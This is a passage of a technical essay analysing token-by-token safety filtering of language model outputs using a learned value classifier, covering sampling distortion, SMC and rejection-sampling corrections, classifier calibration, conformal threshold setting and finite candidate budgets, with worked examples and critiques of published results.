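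These guarantees concern only the probability that a response ends acceptably, not how the filter divides probability among the acceptable responses. The output therefore need not match either conditional distribution to satisfy them. A sampler that always took the token with the highest value would satisfy them too, and it would give the same response to a prompt every time.

### Weighting and resampling

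The acceptance masses that cause the distortion can also correct it, most simply through importance sampling. This method draws M responses with the loop, weights each by the product of the acceptance masses along it, and returns one with probability proportional to its weight. The weight cancels the denominator of the whole-response formula, so the output's distribution approaches the restart distribution as M grows.

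In the two-token example, the weights are 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 for "Yes" and 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 for "Well". Multiplying them by the filtered probabilities, 0.667 and 0.333, recovers the base policy's 0.54 and 0.18. These two products sum to the average weight, 0.72, which is the probability that a response from the base policy passes at every position. Weighting cannot restore "No" followed by a good ending, because the loop never produces it. The correction therefore gives the restart distribution, and it gives the acceptable-ending distribution only when the two are the same.

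With few samples, the correction is only partial. In the example with "aa" and "ba", masking returns "ba" 10% of the time and conditioning returns it 91.7% of the time. If M is 10, all ten samples are "aa" 35% of the time, and then the weights make no difference. Overall, the weighted choice returns "ba" 61% of the time.

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) applies the weights during generation. It keeps many partial responses, called particles, and repeats three steps:

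1. Extend each particle by one token drawn from the filtered policy.
2. Multiply the particle's weight by the acceptance mass at that position.
3. If a few particles hold most of the total weight, draw a new set from the current one, with replacement and in proportion to weight, then make the weights equal again.

Resampling drops particles that have reached positions where the tokens that pass the filter have little total probability, and it copies the others. The program then spends less computation on responses that would end up with a negligible weight. The loop does not compute Z, but Lipkin and colleagues show that the weights can use unbiased estimates of it, which they get from the rejected candidates.

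Their experiments compare one response from local filtering with SMC using five particles, on tasks with hard constraints such as valid SQL or a required JSON format. (Goal inference means translating a described goal into a formal planning language.)

| Task | Accuracy, local filter | Accuracy, with SMC | Seconds per example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text to SQL | 0.569 | 0.608 | 1.07 → 5.33 |
| JSON | 0.781 | 0.903 | 3.78 → 10.51 |
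| Goal inference | 0.180 | 0.528 | 0.77 → 2.62 |
| Molecule design | 0.568 | 0.568 | 0.58 → 1.52 |
| Pattern matching | 0.993 | 0.990 | 0.13 → 0.36 |

SMC had no measurable benefit on the last two tasks, where the local check was exact: it allowed a partial string only if some valid completion existed. On the other tasks, the check also allowed partial strings that could never become valid. SMC's gains there probably come from both removing invalid strings and restoring the relative odds of valid ones. Pattern matching could not have shown a gain from restoring the odds, because it is scored only on whether the string is valid, and local filtering already achieved 99%.

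These weights also have the weakness of depending only on acceptance masses at steps the particle has already taken, so a particle whose later steps have low acceptance mass keeps its full weight until it reaches them. Lipkin and colleagues note that SMC would be exact if its intermediate weights included the true probability of a valid ending, which is the value function for that constraint.

Dang and colleagues approximate that probability with a hidden Markov model, a much simpler sequence model that they train to imitate the language model. A program can compute the chance of a valid completion exactly under this simpler model. On a function-calling task with JSON output and 16 particles, accuracy was 71.6% with this look-ahead and 69.7% with local masking. On text-to-SQL, look-ahead was more accurate than local masking with eight particles (69.1% against 67.2%) but less accurate with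 one (56.2% against 59.8%). Generation with look-ahead took 3 to 10 times as long as unconstrained generation, depending on the size of the Markov model.

### Exact responses without starting from nothing

*Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (Parys, Vaidya and colleagues, 2026) keeps whole-response rejection but reduces its waste. Its method, CARS (unrelated to CARDS), draws a complete response and returns it if it is valid. Otherwise, CARS starts again from the prompt, but it keeps a record of the invalid text it has found.

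The memory is a trie, a tree in which each path from the root spells out a partial response. Whenever CARS draws a response, valid or not, it records every next token that the grammar forbids at each position in the response. It then subtracts the base-policy probability of all the recorded text, so later attempts never generate it. In the paper's example, the grammar allows sums such as 1+0+1 and the model writes "0++". Recording only that string would remove 9% of the probability from future attempts, while recording all the forbidden tokens along its path removes 63%.

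To draw the next token, CARS uses the rule

π(token) × R after the token / R before it,

where R is the probability that the base policy, continuing from that text, avoids everything recorded so far. This has the same form as the rule for the acceptable-ending distribution. Since CARS records only text that can never become valid, R is never below the true probability of a valid ending, and it moves closer as the trie grows.

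The output is exact at every stage, even while R is a poor approximation. Valid responses never enter the trie, so each attempt produces a given valid response with its base-policy probability divided by the total probability that remains. This divisor is the same for every valid response, so their relative odds do not change. SMC, by contrast, is exact only in the limit of many particles.

With a value filter in place of a grammar, CARS would sample from the restart distribution. It could record a token as soon as the token's estimate fell below c, since the restart distribution excludes every response that contains a failing token. It could not sample from the acceptable-ending distribution this way, because text with a value of 0.1 still has acceptable continuations. Checking every possible next token with a classifier would also take a lot of computation, although Parys and colleagues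 point out that CARS stays exact if it skips some of the checks.

Even without a trie, restarting may be practical for a mild filter. At each α, the share of HH-RLHF responses that Einbinder and colleagues' filter left unchanged is roughly the chance that a fresh attempt passes at every token. If that chance were the same for every prompt, restarting would take an average of 1.2 attempts at α = 0.05, 2.3 at α = 0.45 and 7.7 at α = 0.85. The real averages are higher, possibly by a lot, because prompts vary and a few will have hardly any passing responses. But a failed attempt can stop at its first failing token.

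CARS helps most when the grammar allows few tokens at each position and the model often violates it. It works poorly when the invalid responses have little text in common. For example, if a constraint requires a particular token at position 20, each failure rules out only one of a vast number of 19-token beginnings. In one test, which asked for SQL test files and included the grammar in the prompt, no exact method obtained 100 valid samples from the Qwen models within 2,000 attempts.

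### When the distortion matters

Botta and colleagues observe that many tasks require only one good output. If any valid proof of a theorem will do, it doesn't matter that the sampler returns one valid proof twice as often as it should. In such cases, the tokenwise method saves computation without lowering the quality of the output.

The distortion matters more when someone needs a varied set of outputs. Parys and colleagues tested this with fuzzing, in which a program mutates sample inputs to look for bugs in other software. The fuzzer executed about 7,985 lines of an XML parser's code when it started from CARS inputs, compared with 7,115 when it started from local masking inputs. CARS needed 440 attempts to produce 100 valid inputs, and plain whole-response rejection failed to produce 100 in 2,000 attempts. Over-represented responses also bias any estimate made from the samples, such as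 how often the model's acceptable answers recommend seeing a doctor.

The distortion from local masking can matter for a single output too, when the filter tests only part of what the user wants. In the text-to-SQL experiment of Parys and colleagues, every method produced valid queries, but a valid query can still give the wrong answer. Queries from local masking were correct 52.5% of the time, against 57.8% for CARS, which needed only 11% more samples. The grammar only determines whether a query is valid, so the choice between valid queries depends on the model's own probabilities, which masking had distorted.

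The situation is similar for a safety filter on a chat model. Its classifier estimates whether a response will be harmless, while the response's helpfulness and accuracy depend on how the base policy distributes probability among the harmless responses. The loop over-represents responses that needed the most intervention, such as an answer that began badly until the filter steered it, one token at a time, to a harmless ending. Restarting would more often have replaced such an answer with one that was harmless from the beginning. Einbinder and colleagues measured harmlessness, helpfulness and similarity to the base model's output, but did not compare redrawing with restarting, so the size of this effect in chat models is unknown.

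## How errors in the learned value estimate change the filter

The guarantees for whole responses assume exact values. In practice the loop compares c with V̂, and an error in V̂ can make it reject a good token or accept a bad one. The damage depends largely on how many tokens have true values close to the threshold.

### Training the classifier

Einbinder and colleagues trained V̂ on the base policy's responses to 5,000 prompts. They drew 24 responses per prompt for HH-RLHF and 16 for BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, two other datasets of safety-related prompts. The Llama judge labelled each finished response, and every token in the response received that label as its training target. If the base policy would finish a partial response acceptably 70% of the time, about 70% of the continuations are labelled 1, so a well-fitted classifier should output about 0.7. Long partial responses rarely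 occur twice, so the classifier has to generalise from similar ones.

The classifier reads the language model's internal state, called a hidden state, which for Mistral-7B-Instruct is a list of 4,096 numbers. Two layers of the same width transform it, and a third reduces it to a single logit, which a sigmoid function turns into a score between 0 and 1. The classifier has about 34 million weights, roughly half a percent as many as the language model.

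On HH-RLHF, only about one response in seven was unacceptable, and a classifier trained on such data can do well by calling nearly everything acceptable. The team therefore used focal loss, a variant of cross-entropy that gives less weight to examples the classifier already gets right. They also weighted unacceptable responses by 0.7 and acceptable ones by 0.3.

The training loss also includes a smoothness penalty proportional to the squared change in the logit from one token to the next. The team says this stabilises the scores and improves calibration. It could also make the filter less effective, because the filter relies on the score changing at the decisive token and the penalty discourages such changes. In the jewel-thief example, the score had to differ between "advice" and "tips".

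### Good ranking, poor calibration

ROC-AUC, a standard measure of a classifier, is the probability that a randomly chosen acceptable response scores higher than a randomly chosen unacceptable one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Einbinder and colleagues divided each response into quarters and averaged the scores within each quarter. The ROC-AUC was between 0.94 and 0.96 for every quarter on all three datasets.

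Expected calibration error measures how well the scores work as probabilities. It groups predictions by score, compares each group's average score with the share that turned out acceptable, and averages the gaps. The error was 0.13 to 0.16 on HH-RLHF, 0.17 to 0.18 on PKU-SafeRLHF and 0.16 to 0.20 on BeaverTails.

A classifier can rank well and still be badly calibrated, because ranking depends only on the order of the scores. Training with focal loss tends to produce such a classifier. *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation* (Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues, 2020) proves that minimising focal loss gives a classifier that puts the classes in the right order but does not output their true probabilities. With two classes, focal loss pulls every score towards 0.5.

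The class weights distort the scores further. With the team's settings, minimising the expected focal loss gives this relation between the score s and the true value v:

v/(1 − v) = (0.7/0.3) × h(1 − s)/h(s), where h(s) = (1 − s)/s − ln s.

A perfectly trained classifier would therefore score text at 0.5 when its true value is 0.70, and at 0.8 when its true value is 0.97. The second gap, 0.17, is about as large as the measured calibration errors. The formula leaves out the smoothness penalty and ordinary training error, so it isn't suitable for converting the published scores.

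Under this kind of distortion, the score still rises with the true value, so filtering at a score of 0.5 would accept exactly the same tokens as filtering at a true value of 0.70. But c is then not a probability of safety, and an operator who wants every accepted token to have at least a 90% chance of a safe ending cannot get that by setting c = 0.9.

The high ROC-AUC is also limited evidence for the filter, because it compares responses to different prompts. A classifier that had only learned which prompts are dangerous could score well. Such a classifier would give all candidates at a position the same score, so the filter would accept all of them or none. To steer generation, the classifier must correctly rank the possible next tokens after a given text, and the published measures do not test this directly.

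Rohatgi and colleagues describe a related failure, in which the estimate for a text is the true value of the same text without its last token. This estimate is nearly right everywhere, but it doesn't help choose the next token, because every candidate gets the same score. It reflects whether a token was a good choice only one token later, which is one reason their algorithm can backtrack.

### How far an error can move the next-token distribution

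Suppose that every estimate at a position is within η of the true value. Then only tokens with values within η of the threshold can end up on the wrong side of it. Let M₊ be the total base-policy probability of tokens with values from c up to c + η, which the filter should accept but might reject. Let M₋ be the probability of tokens with values from c − η up to c, which it should reject but might accept. Einbinder and colleagues prove that the largest possible total variation distance between the correct filtered policy and the one based on V̂ is the larger of

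M₊/Z and M₋/(Z − M₊ + M₋).

If errors in the value estimate make the filter reject good tokens with total probability r and accept bad tokens with total probability a, the acceptance mass changes from Z to Z − r + a.

- If r is larger than a, the acceptance mass shrinks, so every remaining good token becomes more likely. Only the removed tokens lose probability. They had r/Z, so that is the distance.
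- If a is larger than r, the acceptance mass grows and the remaining good tokens become less likely. Only the added tokens gain probability. They now have a/(Z − r + a), so that is the distance.

The worst case removes all of M₊, and either adds nothing or adds all of M₋.

The corresponding bound for the Gibbs policy, which multiplies each token's probability by exp(λV), is tanh(λη/2). Errors of at most η in V multiply each token's weight by a factor between e^(−λη) and e^(λη). In the worst case, they multiply the weights of one group of tokens by e^(λη) and all other weights by e^(−λη). The first group's probability changes most when it starts at 1/(1 + e^(λη)). It then rises to e^(λη)/(1 + e^(λη)), an increase of tanh(λη/2).

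In the earlier five-token example, only C and D pass the threshold of 0.5. C has a probability of 0.15 and a value of 0.60, and D has a probability of 0.07 and a value of 0.80. The table gives the worst-case distances for different error sizes.

| Largest error η | Hard filter, c = 0.5 | Gibbs bound, λ = 2 | Gibbs bound, λ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.24 |
| 0.10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.46 |
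| 0.11 | 0.68 | 0.11 | 0.50 |
| 0.25 | 0.78 | 0.24 | 0.85 |

Errors of up to 0.10 don't affect the hard filter. At 0.11, the estimate for C can fall to 0.49, so the filter rejects it and D's probability jumps from 0.32 to 1. The Gibbs policy has no such jump. The claim that the hard filter is more robust is therefore true only when the values are further from the threshold than the typical error, which follows from the team's own theory.

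That condition may often fail when the value of the text so far is near c, which is where the filter has most of its effect. Most tokens change the value only slightly, so the candidates at a position tend to have values close to that of the text so far. A large share of the probability is then likely to be on tokens whose values are within η of c. When the value of the text so far is well above c, nearly every candidate passes and errors are harmless.

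Total variation distance also doesn't measure whether a change is an improvement. If an error removes C, the average true value of the next token rises from 0.66 to 0.80, so the response becomes less varied but no less safe. With errors of 0.25, the filter could reject C and accept B, which has a value of 0.25, and the average would fall to 0.37. The Gibbs policy with λ = 2 changes little under these errors partly because it makes little use of the values. Even with exact values, it chooses one of the three failing tokens 56% of the time.

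### Testing the claim of robustness

Einbinder and colleagues also compare the two policies by the average true value of the tokens they choose. They assume an unfavourable pattern of errors, in which V̂ is too low by η for every token above the threshold and too high by η for every token below it. They assume the base policy's average value is below c, and they set λ at each position so that the Gibbs policy's average estimate is exactly c.

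Let M be the probability that the filter picks a token whose true value is below c, and P the probability that the Gibbs policy picks one whose true value is above c. Every token that the filter accepts has an estimate of at least c. Its true value is η higher than the estimate if the token is good and η lower if it is bad, so the filter's average true value is at least c + η(1 − 2M). The same reasoning gives the Gibbs policy an average of exactly c + η(2P − 1). Subtracting the two shows that the filter leads by at least

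2η(1 − M − P),

so it has the higher average whenever M + P is below 1.

Calling the filter "more robust" overstates this result. Even with no errors, the filter has the higher average, 0.66 against 0.50 in the five-token example, because its constraint is stricter. In one of the team's simulations, with 50 equally likely tokens and c = 0.65, the filter's lead shrank from 0.17 at η = 0.05 to 0.11 at η = 0.20, so larger errors lowered its average more than the Gibbs policy's.

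The team's experiment with real models has a similar limitation. They added random noise to V̂ at each decoding step, with a standard deviation of f times the normal variation of V̂ along a response. They compared the filter with controlled decoding, the candidate-reweighting baseline. The table shows the share of responses the judge rated harmless at four of the five noise levels.

| Dataset and method | f = 0 | f = 0.5 | f = 1 | f = 2 |
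|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, filter | 0.935 | 0.930 | 0.925 | 0.945 |
| HH-RLHF, controlled decoding | 0.905 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.890 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, filter | 0.935 | 0.910 | 0.850 | 0.875 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, controlled decoding | 0.795 | 0.825 | 0.825 | 0.795 |
| BeaverTails, filter | 0.925 | 0.915 | 0.890 | 0.895 |
| BeaverTails, controlled decoding | 0.885 | 0.905 | 0.900 | 0.870 |

The filter had the higher rate in 14 of the 15 settings, all except BeaverTails at f = 1. However, it was already ahead on all three datasets without noise. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter's rate fell by 8.5 percentage points with noise at f = 1, while controlled decoding's rose by three. The standard errors are two to three points, so many of the smaller differences could be due to chance.

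The baseline also had a weak setting, λ = 0.2, at which a token with an estimate of 1 gets only 22% more weight than one with an estimate of 0. In the five-token example, the Gibbs policy with this λ raises the average value from 0.26 to 0.27. Because the baseline hardly uses V̂ at this setting, noise in V̂ can lower its performance only slightly. The experiment shows that the filter works with noisy estimates, but a fair test of robustness would have matched the two methods on harmlessness at zero noise.

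Random noise is also a mild error. If each candidate receives its own noise, a token just below the threshold sometimes passes and one just above it sometimes fails. The filter then behaves like the soft acceptance rules described earlier and is still more likely to accept better tokens. A systematic error, by contrast, repeats on every redraw. For example, if the classifier always overrates a certain evasive phrase, that phrase passes every time it is drawn.

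### Errors over a whole response

Small errors at each token can add up to a large change in the distribution over responses. Rohatgi and colleagues show this for a sampler that chooses each token with probability proportional to π × V̂. In their example, the symbols a, b and c are equally likely, and a string is acceptable if it never contains c. The estimate V̂ is exact except when the latest symbol is a, when it is too high by a factor of 1 + ε.

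With ε = 0.1, the sampler writes *a* with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5, a total variation distance of 0.024 for one symbol. The distance between the distributions of whole strings is about 0.19 at 100 symbols and about 0.55 at 1,000. The error grows with ε times the square root of the length, because a small bias in the count of *a*'s becomes easier to distinguish from chance as the string gets longer.

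The error in this example would not affect a hard filter with a low enough threshold, because it never changes which symbols pass. Errors that do change which tokens pass can have effects that grow faster with response length. Suppose V̂ wrongly rejects tokens that have 1% of the probability under the correct filtered policy at every position. Under the correct policy, 63% of 100-token responses contain at least one of these tokens, and the mistaken filter can never produce those responses. The total variation distance between the two response distributions is 0.63. For small errors, this distance grows in proportion to the response length rather than its square root.

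Rohatgi and colleagues also prove that errors do not build up in their sampler if V̂ has the averaging property, because V̂ is then the exact value function for some other scoring of finished responses. For the same reason, the guarantees from the previous section would hold exactly for the hard filter if V̂ had this property, but with a slightly different judge.

The filter also changes which texts the classifier has to score. The classifier was trained only on responses from the base policy, but a filtered response may contain text that the base policy would rarely write. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evolutionary Guided Decoding* that this mismatch limits value-guided methods in general. They address it by generating new responses with the guided model and retraining the value function on those.

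The reported results suggest that the mismatch is real but modest. On a summarisation task with beam search, the base model had an average reward of 3.2, and earlier value-guided methods reached 4.05 and 4.15. Sampling four responses per prompt for training gave 4.25, and the second round of training on guided responses raised this only to 4.3. Training on guided responses would also need a change to suit the threshold filter. If the labels came from filtered responses, the classifier would learn the chance of a good ending under the filter instead of under the base policy. Keeping V as defined would require using the filter only for the opening and sampling the rest of the response from the base policy.

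### Setting the threshold

Since c is not a probability of safety, Einbinder and colleagues choose it by how often the filter would alter acceptable responses. For an exact V, the bound on this rate given in the previous section comes from a martingale argument. Let p be the value at the prompt and Vₜ the value after t tokens, and define

Sₜ = (1 − Vₜ)/Vₜ × p/(1 − p).

By Bayes' rule, Sₜ is the probability of the text so far among unacceptable responses divided by its probability among acceptable ones. It starts at 1, and its average over acceptable responses stays at 1, which makes it a test martingale. In the two-token example from the first section, p is 0.75 and the value is 0.9 after token A and 0.4 after token B, so S is 0.33 after A and 4.5 after B. Among acceptable responses, 84% continue with A and 16% with B, so the average of S is 0.84 × 0.33 + 0.16 × 4.5, which is 1.

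Ville's inequality, from 1939, says that a non-negative martingale that starts at 1 ever reaches a level L with probability at most 1/L. A gambler who starts with one dollar in a fair game, for example, has at most a 5% chance of ever holding 20. The value falls below c exactly when S rises above (1 − c)/c × p/(1 − p), so the false-intervention rate for the prompt is at most

c/(1 − c) × (1 − p)/p.

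In the two-token example with c = 0.5 the bound is 33%, and the true rate is 16%.

For a collection of prompts, the team averages (1 − p)/p, weighting each prompt by the number of acceptable responses it supplies, so prompts with a high p count more. This average equals the overall share of unacceptable responses divided by the overall share of acceptable ones. If 86% of responses are acceptable, as on HH-RLHF, the bound is 0.163 × c/(1 − c). A threshold of c = 0.5 would then alter at most 16% of acceptable responses, and an operator who wanted to alter at most 5% would have to lower c to about 0.23.

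This proof fails for V̂, because without the averaging property S is no longer a martingale. The team therefore sets c from data, using a method called conformal risk control:

1. Let the base policy answer a new set of prompts, and keep only the acceptable responses.
2. Score each response after every token and record its lowest score. The filter would alter the response exactly when this lowest score is below c.
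3. Choose the highest c for which few enough of the recorded scores are below it.

On HH-RLHF, about 860 of the responses to the 1,000 calibration prompts were acceptable. For a target α of 0.05, the rule allows 42 of these 860 responses to have a minimum score below c, so c is the 43rd lowest of the minimum scores. If the next acceptable response comes from the same source as the calibration responses, its minimum score is equally likely to take any rank among the 861, so the chance that it is below c is at most 43/861, or just under 5%.

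The argument uses only ranks, so the guarantee holds for any classifier, however bad. Even a classifier that output random numbers would satisfy it, because the procedure would set c so low that the filter altered only 5% of acceptable responses. That filter would not make the output any safer, so meeting the guarantee does not ensure any reduction in harm.

The guarantee is also an average over prompts, so acceptable answers about medicines or security may be altered far more than 5% of the time if other acceptable answers rarely are. The guarantee assumes that future prompts resemble the calibration prompts, so a change in users or topics can invalidate it. In the team's tests, where the prompts matched, the measured rate stayed close to α across the full range.

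### What the calibrated filter achieves

The table shows Einbinder and colleagues' results with a budget of 40 candidates. The base model's share of harmless responses was 0.84 on HH-RLHF and 0.86 on BeaverTails.

| Dataset | α | Harmless | Helpful | Unchanged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 0.05 | 0.83 | 0.50 | 83% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 64% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.45 | 0.93 | 0.45 | 44% |
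| HH-RLHF | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.42 | 13% |
| BeaverTails | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 85% |
| BeaverTails | 0.25 | 0.86 | 0.56 | 69% |
| BeaverTails | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.56 | 48% |
| BeaverTails | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.47 | 15% |

The standard errors are 1.4 to 2.7 percentage points for harmlessness and 3.5 for helpfulness. On HH-RLHF, the gain at α = 0.25 is suggestive, and the gain at α = 0.45 is about three standard errors, so it is unlikely to be chance. On BeaverTails, there is no visible gain until α = 0.45. An operator who will accept only a few false interventions therefore gets very little added safety.

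A higher c seems to help mainly by requiring better replacements, rather than by catching more bad responses. At α = 0.05 the filter should leave 95% of acceptable responses unchanged, which on HH-RLHF is 80% of all responses. The measured total was 83%, so only about three of the 16 unacceptable responses in every hundred came through unchanged. This is a rough estimate from a few hundred prompts. Although the filter altered most of the unacceptable responses, the share of harmless responses did not rise. With a low threshold, a replacement token only has to be slightly better than the one it replaces, so the response can carry on towards a similar ending.

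The fall in helpfulness is hard to interpret because the judge was told to rate full compliance with a harmful request as helpful, and a refusal or safe alternative as unhelpful. A filter that works therefore has to lower this score on harmful requests. Among safe outputs, the team found no significant loss of helpfulness for the filter, while the other steering methods did worse. On PKU-SafeRLHF, the filter's trade-off between helpfulness and safety was no better than that of the other methods.

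A more serious problem is that the same Llama model labelled the training data, selected the acceptable responses for calibration and judged the results. If it tends to accept a certain kind of harmful answer, the classifier learns to score that kind highly, the filter favours it, and the final evaluation counts it as a success. The model disagreed with the researchers 9% of the time, which is about as large as the gain at α = 0.45.

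Using the same model in training and evaluation can bias the results, as a related experiment shows. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 judge two small Mistral models, one trained on text from each judge. Each judge gave its own student a win rate that was on average 29% higher, in relative terms, than the mean of the two judges' verdicts on one benchmark, and 18% higher on another. With GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, the bias was close to zero. The size of the bias may be quite different for the filter, because its judge only labelled the training text and didn't write it. A second judge from another model family, or human ratings of filtered responses, would show how much of the gain is real.

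### The released value head

The team also released a trained classifier. In *value-steer safety value head (Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3)*, HenDav reports that the classifier was trained on about 61,000 responses and evaluated on 2,178 new prompts from HH-RLHF. It outputs the probability of harm, so its threshold works in the opposite direction from c. The filter rejects tokens that score above the threshold, and a threshold of 0.3 corresponds to c = 0.7.

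At that setting, with eight candidates per position, the share of responses that a Llama judge rated unsafe fell from 0.462 to 0.359. With this many prompts, the difference is too large to be chance. The average helpfulness score, from a separate reward model not used in training, also fell, from 0.532 to 0.466. The base model's unsafe share is almost three times that in the team's paper, so the results are not directly comparable. The filter removed 22% of the unsafe responses here, compared with about 60% in the paper at α = 0.45.

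The release includes a conformal threshold of about 0.80, which corresponds to c = 0.2. HenDav advises against using it for steering because it barely intervenes and leaves the unsafe share close to the base model's. Settings of 0.7 and above are about as safe as the base model or slightly worse. The recommended setting of 0.3 reduces harm but lacks the conformal limit on false interventions.

The release also documents an error that ordinary accuracy tests can miss. A program can compute hidden states for a finished response in one pass, which is a quick way to prepare training data, or token by token, as it does while generating. The two methods should agree in exact arithmetic, but HenDav measured a cosine similarity of only about 0.97 between the resulting hidden states. At that similarity, two vectors of equal length differ by about a quarter of their length.

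According to HenDav, a classifier trained on the one-pass states can classify finished responses well and still fail to steer generation. The filter has to detect the difference a single token makes, and a mismatch of this size could easily hide that difference. The released version therefore uses hidden states recorded during generation.

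## How a fixed number of candidates changes the distribution

The proof that an accepted token is an exact sample assumes that the loop runs until it accepts a candidate. If the loop instead stops after K candidates and falls back to the one with the highest score, the output has a different distribution. A simple formula describes this distribution and gives the size of the error for any K and Z.

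### The distribution after K draws

Each draw fails with probability 1 − Z, so all K fail with probability (1 − Z)ᴷ. In every other case the loop keeps a passing token, and that token follows the filtered policy however many rejections came before it. A passing token y therefore has

probability of returning y = [1 − (1 − Z)ᴷ] × π(y)/Z.

The loop returns a failing token only if all K candidates fail and this token has the highest estimate among them. That happens when every draw scores at most V̂(y), but not every draw scores below V̂(y). For a failing token y,

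probability of returning y = (π-probability of scores up to V̂(y))ᴷ − (π-probability of scores below V̂(y))ᴷ.

If several failing tokens have the same estimate, this formula gives their combined probability. A program that breaks ties by taking the first one drawn divides that probability among them in proportion to π. If all failing tokens have the same estimate, the fallback is a draw from the base policy restricted to failing tokens.

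In the five-token example, the failing tokens, from lowest to highest value, are A (value 0.10, base probability 0.50), E (value 0.20, base probability 0.03) and B (value 0.25, base probability 0.25). With K = 4, the loop returns B with probability 0.78⁴ − 0.53⁴ = 0.291, E with probability 0.53⁴ − 0.50⁴ = 0.016, and A with probability 0.50⁴ = 0.063. The table shows how the distribution changes with K.

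| Token | K = 1 | K = 4 | K = 10 | K = 40 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C (passes) | 0.150 | 0.429 | 0.625 | 0.682 | 0.682 |
| D (passes) | 0.070 | 0.200 | 0.292 | 0.318 | 0.318 |
| B | 0.250 | 0.291 | 0.082 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| E | 0.030 | 0.016 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 0.500 | 0.063 | 0.001 | 0 | 0 |
| Fallback probability | 0.780 | 0.370 | 0.083 | 0.00005 | 0 |
| Average value | 0.26 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.66 | 0.66 |

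With one candidate the sampler is the base policy, because the fallback returns whatever token it drew. The odds of C to D, the passing tokens, are 15 to 7 in every column. The odds between failing tokens change because the fallback returns the highest-scoring candidate, and a small K can make a failing token more common than under the base policy. B's probability rises from 0.25 under the base policy to 0.33 at K = 2, and falls below 0.25 only at K = 5. Most of B's gain comes from A, which the fallback returns only when all K draws are A.

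### The distance from the filtered policy

The total variation distance between this sampler and the filtered policy is exactly (1 − Z)ᴷ, which is the probability that the sampler returns a failing token. The filtered policy never returns one. No event has a larger difference in probability, because the sampler makes every passing token less likely and only failing tokens more likely.

The distance from the filtered policy is the same whichever failed candidate the fallback picks. No other rule for choosing among the K draws can get closer, because when all K fail, it must return a failing token.

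Block and Polyanskiy (2023), in *The Sample Complexity of Approximate Rejection Sampling*, study the general problem of choosing one of n independent draws from one distribution so that the result is close to a sample from another. Suppose that the target makes no item more than M times as likely as the source does. Rejection sampling then accepts none of the n draws with probability at most e^(−n/M). The filtered policy multiplies the probability of each passing token by 1/Z, so M = 1/Z and the bound is e^(−KZ). For an error of at most δ at one position, it is therefore enough to have

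K = ln(1/δ)/Z.

The exact requirement replaces Z in the denominator with −ln(1 − Z), which is slightly larger. For Z = 0.22 and δ = 0.01, the simple formula gives 21 draws, while 19 are enough.

A hard filter is an unusually easy target to sample from. Block and Polyanskiy prove that, knowing only that the KL divergence from the target to the source is at most D, reaching an error of ε can require at least ½ × e^(D/2ε) draws. The hard cases are targets that put a small probability, 2ε, on an item that the source almost never produces. In the five-token example, D is 1.51, and the worst target with that divergence would need more than 10³² draws for an error of 0.01. The filter needs only 19 because it raises the probability of every passing token by the same factor, so no passing token is disproportionately rare in the source.

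The next table gives the probability of a fallback at a single position, and the smallest budget that keeps it to 1%.

| Acceptance mass Z | K = 10 | K = 40 | K = 80 | Budget for 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 7 |
| 0.22 | 0.083 | < 0.0001 | < 0.0001 | 19 |
| 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.13 | 0.017 | 90 |
| 0.01 | 0.90 | 0.67 | 0.45 | 459 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 4,603 |

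With 40 candidates, the fallback probability is at most 1% wherever Z is at least 0.11. With the eight candidates that HenDav uses for the released classifier's recommended configuration, it is at most 1% only where Z is at least 0.44. At a position like the one in the five-token example, that configuration would fall back 14% of the time.

### Errors over a whole response

The same argument works for complete responses. A response that used the fallback contains a failing token, so its probability under the filtered distribution is zero. For a response that never used the fallback, the sampler's probability is the filtered probability multiplied by 1 − (1 − Z)ᴷ at each position, so it never exceeds the filtered probability. The total variation distance between the sampler's distribution over responses and the filtered one therefore equals the probability that the sampler uses the fallback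 at least once.

That probability is at most the sum of the fallback probabilities at the separate positions. If none of them exceeds δ, the distance for a response of up to T tokens is at most Tδ. To keep the whole response within ε of the filtered distribution, it is enough to have

K = ln(T/ε)/Z,

where Z is the smallest acceptance mass at any position the filter can reach. With Z = 0.22 throughout, a budget of 40 keeps a 200-token response within 1%. Doubling the length to 400 tokens adds only about three draws to the required budget.

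Low acceptance masses affect the chance of a fallback far more than sequence length does. If one of the 200 positions has an acceptance mass of Z = 0.01, the sampler falls back there 67% of the time with K = 40 candidates, whatever the acceptance masses at the other 199.

Limiting the number of draws also limits how much the sampler can over-represent responses that needed a lot of intervention. At Z = 0.001, the unlimited loop multiplies a passing token's probability by 1,000. With K draws, the factor is at most K, because the sampler can only return a token it drew, and the chance of drawing y at least once in K attempts is at most K × π(y). With K = 40 and the same Z, the factor is 39. However, the sampler then returns a failing token 96% of the time, so it reduces the distortion only by giving up most of the filtering.

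### Which guarantees survive a finite budget

With a finite number of candidates, the filtered policy's chance of an acceptable ending is no longer guaranteed to be at least c, even if the values are exact, because a fallback token has a value below c. The policy is still guaranteed to do at least as well as the base policy.

If the values are exact, the sampler does at least as well on average as the base policy for any K, even where no token passes. If the first candidate passes, the sampler returns it. If it fails, the sampler returns either a passing token, which has a higher value, or the best of K failed candidates, which has at least as high a value. The first candidate is an ordinary draw from π, so the returned token's average value is at least the base policy's average. The backward argument used for the filtered policy then extends this result from the end of the response to the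 prompt.

The same comparison shows that, at a single position, a larger K can only raise the average value. In the example, the average rises from 0.26 with one candidate to 0.50 with four and 0.63 with ten.

The limit α on false interventions also holds when the number of candidates, K, is fixed. The sampler alters a response only if the first candidate fails at some position, and whether that happens doesn't depend on how many more candidates it draws. An operator can therefore change K without recalibrating c.

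### Where the acceptance mass is small or zero

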